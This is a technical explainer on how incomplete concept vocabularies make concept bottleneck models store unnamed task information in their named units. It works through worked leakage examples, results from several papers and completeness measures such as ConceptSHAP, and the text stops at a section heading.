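# How incomplete concept vocabularies make named units carry unnamed information

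## Concept bottleneck models and incomplete vocabularies

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that computes its answer in two stages. It first predicts a fixed list of properties that people named in advance, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then computes the answer from those predictions alone. The list is the model's concept vocabulary. The design appeals most in fields such as medicine, where a person has to check the model's work, because they can inspect the intermediate predictions and correct any that are wrong. It runs into problems when the list leaves out something the task needs.

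*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts are standard biopsy features such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tissue looks under the microscope. Once the cancer has spread, the right treatment also depends on the metastases, but no concept in the vocabulary names them. If anything in the tissue hints at spread, training can encode that information in the number meant to represent tumour grade, an effect known as leakage. A clinician who reads the grade then does not see what the recommendation is based on. If she corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to tumour grade.

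### The parts, and what a user expects of them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the modern form of the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of an ordinary image network to have one neuron per concept, and added a training penalty that pulls each neuron towards the true value of its concept. Each of these neurons is a named unit. The concept encoder, g, maps the input x to the named units, and the head, f, maps the units to the task answer. The whole model is therefore f(g(x)), and the head has access to the image only through the units. Two-stage models of this kind already existed for recognising faces and animals, but end-to-end networks, which learn to go straight from input to answer, had overtaken them in accuracy.

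A user expects to be able to read the reasons for such a model's answer and to correct the model when it is wrong. In one of the two tasks that Koh and colleagues studied, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, a radiologist can check whether the model predicted a narrow joint space, then change that value and see whether the grade falls. If a bone spur the model predicted is only an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that unit, and the head computes a new grade. A network that predicts concepts only as a side output can't be corrected this way, because editing that output doesn't change the answer.

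Both expectations assume that a unit represents only its concept. Koh and colleagues proposed using concept accuracy on held-out data to estimate how well units match the true concepts, and their models did well, with an average concept error of about 3% on the bird task. But for a yes/no concept, concept accuracy measures only whether the unit's value falls on the correct side of a threshold. It doesn't measure how far the value lies from the threshold, and the head can use that distance.

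### Three ways to train, three kinds of unit

Each training example needs an input, the true concept values c and the true answer y. Training minimises two losses, L_c for wrong concept predictions and L_y for wrong task answers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts from the input, and the head separately learns to predict the answer from the *true* concept values. The two parts meet only at test time, when the head has to work with the encoder's imperfect predictions. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head to the encoder's predictions, so that the head can adapt to the encoder's habitual errors. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

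λL_c + L_y

where λ, the concept supervision weight, sets how heavily concept errors count against task errors. At λ = 0 nothing ties the units to their names and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network; as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Only in joint training do task errors reshape the encoder itself.

| Training regime | The encoder learns from | The head learns from | Error on 200 bird species |
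|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept labels | true concept values | 24.0% |
| Sequential | concept labels | the encoder's predictions | 24.3% |
| Joint | concept labels and task answers | the encoder's predictions | 19.9% |
| Standard (no concepts) | task answers | the encoder's activations | 17.5% |

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, joint training closed more than half of the gap to the standard network on the bird task. On the knee task, all three bottleneck models did about as well as the standard network or slightly better, so the bottleneck does not always reduce accuracy.

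The joint bird model used λ = 0.01 and the knee model λ = 1. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same two values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on λ. The bird value is less lax than it looks because the loss of Koh and colleagues sums the penalties of all 112 bird concepts, which together weigh 1.12 times as much as an average single penalty would at λ = 1. Values of λ from two papers are comparable only if both papers sum the concept penalties or both average them.

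The other design choice is what a unit passes to the head. A hard unit passes a yes or a no, a soft unit passes a probability between 0 and 1, and a logit unit passes an unbounded score ℓ, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) would turn into a probability. Scores of 0, 3 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, about 0.95 and about 0.998. A hard unit turns scores of 3 and 6 into the same "yes". A soft unit keeps a small difference between them and a logit unit keeps a large one, so a head that reads logits has much more room to treat the two cases differently. Parisini and colleagues train the encoder and head independently in "hard" models and jointly in "soft" and "logit" models, so their labels describe both what a unit passes and how the model is trained.

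### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the true one at test time. Suppose a photograph shows a crow in evening light, and the encoder predicts brown wings, so the head picks a brown species. A person looks at the photograph and reports that the wings are black. The "black wing" unit is then raised, the "brown wing" unit is lowered, and the head recomputes the species from the corrected values and all the unchanged ones. The person doesn't need to know what a crow is. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) gives as its main reason for using interventions that most people can report a wing colour or a beak length, but few can name the species without special training.

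In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues corrected all the colours of a wing together because they assumed a person would state the colour once rather than answer a series of yes/no questions. Logit units have no natural value for "true", so they set each unit to the 95th percentile of its training values for a yes and the 5th percentile for a no. They suspected that this was partly why corrections helped their joint and sequential models less than their independent one. When they fed probabilities to the head instead of logits, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

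On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. But setting every concept to its true value made a joint knee model with λ lowered to 0.01 perform slightly worse. Its units' outputs had diverged from the concept values, and the head had learned to rely on those outputs.

These experiments use stored labels in place of a person's corrections, which assumes that experts make no mistakes. They also eventually correct every concept, which few users would do. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that a model may have hundreds of concepts and that an overseer will usually check only a handful. An intervention changes a value only inside the model, so correcting a "swelling" unit can improve the predicted grade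 even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

### What it means for a vocabulary to be incomplete

Stating the problem exactly takes two quantities from information theory. The entropy of the answer, H(Y), measures in bits how uncertain one is about it before seeing anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, 200 equally likely bird species have about 7.6 bits, and an answer that never varies has none. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the concept values C. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that new knowledge brings, so that I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is what one learns about the answer by seeing the input X. The quantity that matters here is the conditional version:

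I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

The conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C) is how much someone who already knows the true value of every concept C would still learn about the answer Y by looking at the input X. A vocabulary is incomplete when this amount is above zero. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines a complete vocabulary as one for which I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, and illustrates incompleteness with an animal classifier that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales.

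C stands for the true concept values, not the encoder's predictions, so incompleteness depends on the vocabulary, the task and the data, not on the trained model. Changing λ or the type of unit can affect how a model handles the missing information, but it doesn't change how incomplete the vocabulary is.

Verghese and colleagues use a different test and call a vocabulary incomplete when H(Y|C) is above zero, that is, when the concepts leave any doubt about the answer at all. Rearranging the formula above gives the relation between the two tests:

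H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C)

The two tests disagree when I(Y;X|C) is zero but the last term is positive. The answer is then uncertain given the concepts, and seeing the input would not help. In the biopsy example, suppose a group of patients have identical concept values, but half need one treatment and half need another. The concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If the tissue clearly shows which patients have metastases, and this settles the treatment, then I(Y;X|C) is also 1 bit and the vocabulary is incomplete on both tests. If the tissue only allows a guess that is right 90% of the time for either treatment, I(Y;X|C) is about 0.53 bits. If the tissue bears no trace of whether the cancer has spread, I(Y;X|C) is zero while H(Y|C) is still 1 bit.

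In the last case, adding concepts read from the same slides would not help, and the clinic would need a body scan. The missing information also cannot leak into the named units, because the encoder computes them from the slide, which does not contain it. I(Y;X|C) is therefore the better definition for studying what named units may carry. The choice of definition makes no difference in the theoretical setting of Verghese and colleagues, because they assume that the known and unknown concepts together determine the answer and that an ideal model could read all of them from the input.

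### The bird dataset

Most experiments on incomplete vocabularies use CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered its 11,788 images of 200 species from Flickr. They took their list of attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The list has 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled every image for these attributes.

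The raw labels are noisy because each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might see a red belly where another saw a reddish-brown one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures had the label "black wing", for example, every crow picture received it. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. Most later work uses this version of the labels.

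Because of the vote, all pictures of a species share one profile of 112 values, even where the wing is out of view or where males and females look different. The "true" concept values therefore describe the species rather than the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the full set of concepts is complete by construction, since each species has its own profile. When Parisini and colleagues trained a head on the true values, it classified every test bird correctly. With only 22 of the 112 concepts, its accuracy was 83.6%. Experimenters thus make CUB incomplete by deleting concepts. This gives them close control over the incompleteness, but the gaps that occur in practice are less tidy than a deleted wing colour.

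### Why vocabularies usually have gaps

Espinosa Zarlenga regards incompleteness as normal in real datasets, for two reasons. The first is the cost of annotation. Workers labelling CUB had to answer 28 questions about each of 11,788 images, about 330,000 answers in total, but amateurs could at least attempt questions such as wing colour. Medical concepts often require trained annotators, who are scarcer. According to *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, a layperson can recognise some of the 13 attributes in one large chest X-ray dataset, such as a fracture, but others, such as an enlarged heart, require a nurse or physician, and some require a radiologist.

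The second reason is that people have to write the list before they know everything the model will need. A vocabulary written to describe tumour tissue may do that well and still fail when someone uses it to choose treatments.

Concept vocabularies can be incomplete even for medical diagnoses, which Koh and colleagues observe often have official definitions in terms of standard concepts. Osteoarthritis, for example, is defined in terms of bone spurs and narrowed joints. The knee X-ray dataset that Koh and colleagues used came with 18 clinical concepts, but they dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays, leaving the encoder too few positive examples to learn from. Radiologists had also recorded most of the concepts only for participants who reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and everyone else received zeros.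 As a result, the concept values could not distinguish most knees of the lowest grade from those of the next grade up, so they merged the two grades, removing that distinction from the task.

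## Why training stores missing information in named units

When the input contains information that the task needs but no concept names, a jointly trained model can reduce its total loss by storing that information in a named unit. The trade-off is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### A model with one named unit

Suppose half of all birds have black wings (c) and half have forked tails (u), and the two properties are independent. Each of the four combinations is a species, photographs show both properties clearly, and the vocabulary names only c. Someone who knows only whether a bird's wings are black can rule out two species but has to guess between the other two. A photograph would show which of the two it is, so I(Y;X|C) is 1 bit.

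The model has a single soft unit, "black wing". An exact unit would output 0 or 1, and the head would pick the right species half the time. The table compares the exact unit with one that uses four values.

| Black wing (c) | Forked tail (u) | Exact unit | Leaking unit | Concept loss of the leaking unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.3 | 0.357 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.7 | 0.357 |
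| yes | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |

Every output of the leaking unit falls on the correct side of 0.5, so its concept accuracy is 100%. A head that divides the range at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 also gets every species right. Birds at 0.1 and 0.3 differ only in the tail, and none of them has a black wing. But a user who reads 0.3 will probably take it as doubt about whether the wing is black.

The last column gives the cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes/no predictions. It equals −ln p when the model gave probability p to the truth. Natural logarithms measure information in nats, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. When the wing is not black, an output of 0.1 gives the truth a probability of 0.9 and costs 0.105 nats, while an output of 0.3 costs 0.357. The mean over all four species is 0.231. An exact unit has no concept loss, but it leaves the head with two equally likely species and therefore a task loss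 of ln 2, or 0.693. The leaking unit allows a task loss of zero. The joint loss λL_c + L_y comes to:

exact unit: λ × 0 + 0.693 = 0.693

leaking unit: λ × 0.231 + 0 = 0.231λ

Leaking therefore pays whenever λ is below 0.693/0.231, which is 3.0.

Leaking saves 0.693 nats, which equals the 1 bit of I(Y;X|C). In general, a leak can reduce the task loss by at most I(Y;X|C), compared with exact units and the best possible head. A more incomplete vocabulary therefore offers a larger reward for leaking. If the photographs were so blurred that the encoder could guess the tail correctly only 90% of the time, the saving would fall to 0.368 nats and the limit on λ, for the same four outputs, would fall to 1.6.

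### How large λ would have to be

The limit of 3.0 holds only for those four outputs. If the unit outputs 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 instead, its mean concept loss drops to 0.015 nats. The four species still have different values, and leaking now lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 46. Moving the values closer to 0 and 1 raises the limit further. With no noise and a head of unlimited precision, no finite λ would make the exact unit the best choice.

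In practice, noise limits how close two outputs can be for the head to separate them reliably. Photographs of the same species vary, so the unit's output varies even when neither property changes. Suppose the standard deviation of this variation is 0.02. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 are then ten standard deviations apart, and the head can separate them almost perfectly. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.02 are only half a standard deviation apart, and the head separates them correctly only about 60% of the time.

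The size of the head's weights also limits leakage. A linear head scores each species by multiplying the unit's value by a weight and adding a constant, and the differences between scores determine the probabilities. To favour the right species over its neighbour with 95% probability, the two species' weights must differ by about 29 if the unit outputs 0.1 and 0.3, and by about 590 if it outputs 0.01 and 0.02. Training often penalises such large weights. If the weights of neighbouring species can differ by at most W, a gap of d between the two outputs lowers task loss by at most Wd/4 and raises concept loss by at least λd/2, so leaking through a soft unit cannot reduce the total loss once λ exceeds W/2.

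| Outputs for the four species | Mean concept loss (nats) | Leaking pays for λ below | Weight difference the head needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.231 | 3.0 | 29 |
| Soft: 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.015 | 46 | 590 |
| Logit: −10, −5, 5, 10 | 0.003 | 205 | 1.2 |

This second bound largely does not apply to logit units, as the last row shows. The concept loss hardly distinguishes a score of −5 from one of −10, but a head with small weights can distinguish them.

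Leaking also adds less to the concept loss when the named concept is uncertain, because small deviations from a correct probability of 0.5 add very little loss, whereas deviations from a certain "no" add loss in proportion to their size. Suppose the wing is out of view and the correct probability is 0.5. A unit that outputs 0.45 for a plain tail and 0.55 for a forked one raises the concept loss by only 0.005 nats, so this leak lowers the total loss for λ up to about 138.

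A single unit is also enough for a leak. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the penalty on each unit has a weight of just 0.01. Together, the 112 penalties keep most units close to their concepts, but they do little to stop one unit from drifting from its concept.

### Repurposing and incidental leakage

The arithmetic so far applies only to joint training. In sequential training, nothing rewards the encoder for separating 0.1 from 0.3, but the units still leak. Work on leakage often merges two effects with different causes. Repurposing occurs when task errors change the encoder so that a unit carries information its concept does not contain. Incidental leakage is input structure that remains in a soft score even when the encoder was trained without task labels.

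*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* compares sequential and joint models on knee X-rays, using models with a single named unit for one of ten knee concepts. The baseline was a head that received the true value of that concept, and its typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. The sequential models matched this baseline on one concept and beat it on the other nine, by at most 0.09. The joint models beat it by 0.11 to 0.36. Their errors, from 0.44 to 0.50, were close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so predictions from one jointly trained unit could be nearly as accurate as predictions from ten, whichever concept the unit was named after.

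Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, looked for the missing concept inside the units. Their inputs were seven functions of three independent random numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two of the numbers were positive. The vocabulary named only the signs of the first two. Those signs determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the third number, so the true concept values allow an accuracy of 75% at best. Jointly trained models with only these two units exceeded 90% at every λ tested up to 0.1, but lost much of this advantage at larger values.

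They then tried to predict the sign of the third number from each unit separately. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each unit reached about 0.75. Some of that predictive power does not come from the gap in the vocabulary, because in a model with all three signs named, the units for the first two numbers still predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.65.

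### Leakage without any task labels

The best demonstration of incidental leakage is an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues on handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a head given those values could only guess. They first trained the encoder on these labels alone. A head then trained on the encoder's probabilities reached 69% accuracy.

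Their explanation is that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance varies with other features of the image. The digits in their data differed most along one combination of pixels, which alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a four" scores were strongly correlated with that combination (−0.72).

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect geometrically. In the simplest case, a soft unit projects the input onto one direction and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The projection discards everything at right angles to that direction but keeps the order of inputs along it. One of the paper's datasets resembles the two-coin example. It has four clusters of points in a plane, centred at (−1, −2),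 (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The lower two lack the concept, the upper two have it, and the answer corresponds to the unnamed coin u.

A horizontal line separates the two values of the concept, so a unit that learns the concept will measure height. A sigmoid unit that multiplies height by 1.1 turns the four centres' heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2 into about 0.10, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.90. These are nearly the outputs of the leaking unit in the first table, although this unit learned only from the concept labels. When Lockhart and colleagues trained encoders on this data, a simple classifier recovered the answer from the soft unit with 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49.5% after they made the unit hard by rounding its output to yes or no. They repeated the digit test with threes and fours as the absent digits, and accuracy was 67.3% with soft units and 50.5% with hard ones.

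A concept probability can leak information about the class even when it is correct. In another dataset, all examples of one class lie where the two values of the concept overlap, so the concept cannot be determined from the input. The correct output for these examples is a probability near 0.5, which reveals their class. Accuracy on this data was 99.7% with soft units and 51.9% with hard units. Better concept predictions would not remove this kind of leakage, because the encoder's predictions are already correct.

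Incidental leakage also accumulates across units. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values and labelling each image by which side it fell on. With one such concept, soft scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 59.2% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for the yes/no values. With 100 concepts, the accuracies were 92.4% and 78.3%, compared with 99% for a network that received the pixels directly. The leakage is the extra accuracy of the soft scores over the yes/no values, which grew from 3 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the yes/no values themselves is not leakage, because the true concept values contain the information behind it.

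The amount of unnamed information that leaks into named units this way depends on modelling choices unrelated to the concepts. On a small synthetic task where the true concept values gave 74.5% accuracy, a sequential model reached 95.9% with unbounded outputs and 89.5% with sigmoid outputs. High task accuracy from soft units is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts matter for the task.

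### What saliency maps add

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* also used saliency maps to find the pixels in a photograph that most influence each unit. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. These maps don't by themselves show repurposing, because independently trained models had the same fault even though task errors never reach their encoders.

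The bird labels are a more likely cause. Because every photograph of a species has the same concept values, any feature that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour. Two follow-up studies are consistent with this. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that bird models can predict a concept such as bill length without seeing the bill. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) compared two ways of labelling chest X-rays. Models trained with the same concept labels for every image in a class produced nearly identical maps for different concepts. Models trained with separate labels for each image used distinct features for different concepts, though some of these features were still outside the correct region. Two of the models with class-wide labels predicted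 their concepts with only 60% and 68% accuracy, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Saliency maps reveal a problem with what the encoder has learned to detect, and this problem can arise even when the vocabulary is complete. They don't measure how much information a unit carries about the answer.

### Removing concepts from five datasets

The early demonstrations used small or artificial tasks, and few of them varied the vocabulary while holding the rest fixed. Parisini and colleagues did this on five datasets, training models on the full vocabulary and on a reduced one for each. To check that the removed concepts mattered, they also trained a head on the true values of the remaining concepts. One dataset is a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number task in which the numbers are correlated, two contain computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, and the other two are CUB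 and a collection of skin-lesion images.

| Dataset | Task | Concepts removed | Accuracy from true values, full vocabulary | Accuracy from true values, reduced vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | at least two positive? | 1 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | 8 classes | 2 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3D shapes (3dshapes) | 12 classes | 2 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 200 species | 90 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
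| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | benign or malignant | 8 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

They trained jointly optimised soft models on five datasets at a low, an intermediate and a high value of λ. This gave fifteen comparisons, with five models on each side of each one. They scored each model for concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage, which measure how much more the units reveal about the answer, and about each other, than the true concept values do. They counted a set of models as leakier only if both scores were clearly higher, or if one was clearly higher and the other about the same.

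By this rule, the reduced vocabulary caused more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and the increase was significant at low and intermediate λ. The direction of the effect is well supported, since it appears in tasks as different as toy numbers and skin lesions. Its size is harder to interpret because the scores are averages over a model's units, and a bird model with 22 units averages over different concepts than one with 112.

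Task accuracy matched the prediction from the two-coin example. At low λ, models with a reduced vocabulary were about as accurate as those with the full one, because leakage made up for the missing concepts. At high λ, their accuracy fell. Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft bird models on vocabularies of different sizes and found that missing concepts hurt independently trained models more than models trained in other ways. He attributes this to independent training limiting leakage about the task.

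More leakage alone does not prove that a vocabulary is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues also kept all the concepts but gave the model a linear head for a task that no linear function of the concepts can solve. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. The encoder receives the input and has several layers, so training can use it to compute part of what the head cannot and store the result in the units. The true concept values fully determine the answer in this case, so adding concepts would address the wrong problem.

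### Why leakage does not fall to zero

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage decreases as λ rises, in both soft and logit models. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) used a different measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They trained joint soft models on synthetic data in which 840 of the 1,000 input features influenced the answer without influencing any concept. Leakage again fell as λ rose, regardless of the number of concepts, though they call this experiment preliminary.

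Parisini and colleagues show how λ affects a single unit in a smaller example. The model had two concepts, and the answer was "yes" if either was present, so the vocabulary was complete. At λ = 1, the first unit's outputs clustered partly by the value of the other concept and by the answer. At λ = 0.01, they followed the answer more closely than the unit's own concept.

But the leakage scores level off above zero once λ passes a certain value, which differs between datasets and types of unit. They stay higher for logit units than for soft ones. A flaw in the scores probably doesn't explain this, because hard models score close to zero on the same datasets. Parisini and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to units that can carry more information than the yes/no labels they represent.

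The two mechanisms in this section may explain how that spare capacity gets filled. With a higher λ, large gaps between outputs raise the total loss, but smaller gaps can still lower it, and for logit units even large gaps between confident scores barely raise the concept loss. Incidental leakage also remains, because joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows. The digit experiment showed that sequentially trained soft units leak even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. This leakage doesn't depend on task errors, so λ doesn't directly control it.

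Raising λ further eventually does damage. On the three-number task, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50, even though the vocabulary was complete. On the 3D shapes, the leakage of soft models rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring leakage at several values of λ and choosing one from the range where leakage is lowest.

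## Measuring whether a vocabulary covers the task

A leak can lower the task loss by at most I(Y;X|C), so this quantity is useful to know before training a concept bottleneck model. Calculating it exactly for photographs or tissue slides is impossible because it would require the full probability distribution of the images. But a few ordinary classifiers, trained on the dataset's existing labels, can provide a rough estimate.

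### Three accuracies to compare

Parisini and colleagues make this check the first step in designing a concept-based model. The designer trains a linear head on the true concept values and measures its accuracy on held-out examples, then trains larger heads on the same values until accuracy stops rising. She also trains an end-to-end network on the raw input, without concept labels, to estimate how accurate an unrestricted model can be. The heads never see an encoder's predictions, so neither encoder errors nor leakage can affect their accuracy.

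If a larger head beats the linear one, the answer depends on combinations of concepts that a linear head can't compute. If the best head still falls short of the end-to-end network, the input contains something useful that the vocabulary leaves out. If both do badly, the input may lack the information, in which case no concepts read from it would help. In the black-wing example, every head stops at 50% while a network given the photographs reaches 100%, so the missing tail accounts for the whole gap.

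Parisini and colleagues consider a task unsuited to a concept-based approach with a given dataset when even complex heads do badly and no further concept labels are available.

The end-to-end network gives a sometimes poor estimate of the ceiling. Koh and colleagues also trained networks that predict the concepts as a side output but still use all their activations to produce the answer. These networks had lower error than the standard end-to-end networks on both tasks, with 16.2% against 17.5% on birds and 0.425 against 0.441 of a grade on knees. The estimate should therefore come from the best unrestricted model available.

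Comparing the head with even a good standard network can miss a gap in the vocabulary, because the head receives true concept values while the network has to work from pixels. Using only 22 of the 112 bird concepts leaves some species indistinguishable, but Parisini and colleagues' head still reached 83.6% accuracy with them, slightly more than the 82.5% of Koh and colleagues' standard network. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that 22 concepts are enough.

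A fairer comparison follows from the definition of incompleteness. Since I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C), the second classifier should receive both the input and the true concept values. The difference between the two classifiers' held-out cross-entropies estimates I(Y;X|C). In the black-wing example, the first classifier has a cross-entropy of 1 bit and the second has 0 bits, so the estimate is 1 bit, which is correct. With real data, the estimate can be too high or too low because neither classifier will be optimal.

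### The completeness score

An accuracy of 50% is worthless on a task with two equally common answers and impressive on one with 200. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, put tasks on a common scale by subtracting the accuracy of guessing and dividing by what a full model gains over guessing:

completeness = (A_C − A_0) / (A_full − A_0)

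A_C is the best accuracy that the concepts alone allow, A_full is the accuracy of the unrestricted model, and A_0 is the accuracy of a random guess. The score is 0 when the concepts are no better than guessing and 1 when they recover all of the full model's accuracy. For the vocabulary that names only "black wing" it is

(0.50 − 0.25) / (1.00 − 0.25) = 1/3

Adding "forked tail" raises it to 1.

The score need not rise steadily as a vocabulary grows. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of its m independent concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, so m − 1 concepts score 0 and the full set scores 1. A concept may therefore be necessary even if adding it leaves the score unchanged.

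The choice of A_0 matters when some answers are more common than others. Suppose the task is to say whether a bird belongs to the species with black wings and a forked tail. The concept "black wing" allows 75% accuracy, but so does always answering "no", because three quarters of the birds belong to other species. The concept scores 0.5 if A_0 is the 50% accuracy of a coin flip, and 0 if A_0 is the accuracy of the best constant answer. The constant answer is the safer baseline, although a score of 0 is too low here. Knowing the wing colour reduces the uncertainty about the answer from 0.81 bits to 0.5, but it doesn't improve accuracy because it never changes the best guess.

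The table gives the score for the reduced vocabularies of Parisini and colleagues, with the constant answer as baseline. A_full, the accuracy of a head given the true values of the full vocabulary, was 99.9% for skin lesions and 100% elsewhere.

| Dataset | Accuracy from true values, reduced vocabulary | Best constant answer | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 78.6% | 50% | 0.57 |
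| Flat shapes | 74.9% | 17% | 0.70 |
| 3D shapes | 65.5% | 12.5% | 0.61 |
| Birds | 83.6% | 0.5% | 0.84 |
| Skin lesions, if half are benign | 84.0% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Skin lesions, if 80% are benign | 84.0% | 80% | 0.20 |

Birds and skin lesions each lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy, but their completeness scores could be far apart, depending on how common benign lesions are. The number of deleted concepts is an equally poor guide to completeness. The bird vocabulary lost 90 of its 112 concepts and has the highest score, while the three-number vocabulary lost one of three and scores 0.57.

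A single score can also hide which classes the vocabulary fails to cover. Among the flat shapes, the class of a square or an ellipse depends on its size and rotation, while the class of a heart depends on its position. The reduced vocabulary lacks both position concepts. A head can therefore classify every square and ellipse, which make up two thirds of the images, but does no better than chance among four classes for each heart. This gives an expected accuracy of 75%, almost exactly the measured value. Yeh and colleagues' per-class score, which uses only that class's examples, would reveal this pattern.

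### Dividing the score among concepts

Yeh and colleagues also ask how much each concept contributes, and answer with ConceptSHAP. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a vocabulary of m concepts, the share of concept i is

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

where S runs over all subsets of the other concepts and η is the completeness score of a subset. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum equal to the average gain from adding concept i, over every order in which the concepts could arrive. "Black wing" adds 1/3 if it arrives before "forked tail" and 2/3 if it arrives after, so its share is 1/2. The tail has the same share, and together they make up the full score of 1.

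This is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following conditions. The shares sum to the total score. Interchangeable concepts receive equal shares. A concept receives a share of zero if adding it to any subset leaves that subset's score unchanged. If two completeness scores are combined in a weighted sum, the shares combine with the same weights.

Yeh and colleagues applied this method to a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They found four concepts in its activations that together have a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The concepts' published shares of this score are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These sum to 0.90 instead of the 0.97 that the first condition requires, so they are best treated as approximate.

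A concept with a large share doesn't necessarily have a strong effect on the output. When Yeh and colleagues appended phrases typical of the first concept, such as complaints about a waste of time, the network's average score for a review fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases typical of the second concept lowered it only to 0.364, even though that concept has the larger share. They guess that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first one misses.

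Calculating each concept's exact share of the completeness score requires a score for every subset of the concepts. Ten knee concepts have 1,024 subsets, each needing its own classifier, and 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³, so in practice a large vocabulary would need a random sample of subsets. The shares also divide the score only among concepts already in the vocabulary, so they cannot show which concept is missing.

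For a single yes/no concept and a yes/no answer, no training is necessary. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derive the best achievable accuracy from simple averages. With the concept c and the answer h both coded as +1 or −1, it is

A_C = 1/2 + 1/2 × Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| × P(c = ℓ)

where ℓ takes the values +1 and −1. The formula holds because the best classifier gives the more common answer for each value of the concept. If the answers in a group average a, the more common one makes up (1 + |a|)/2 of the group. In the task of recognising one species, half of the black-winged birds are a "yes", so their average is 0 and the best accuracy is 50%. All the other birds are a "no", which gives 100%, and the overall figure is the 75% found above.

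The same counting works for several concepts if you group examples by their full profile of values. But k concepts allow 2^k profiles, and any profile that occurs only once looks perfectly predictive. With more than a few concepts, a trained head tested on held-out examples is more reliable.

### Completeness for a model and for a task

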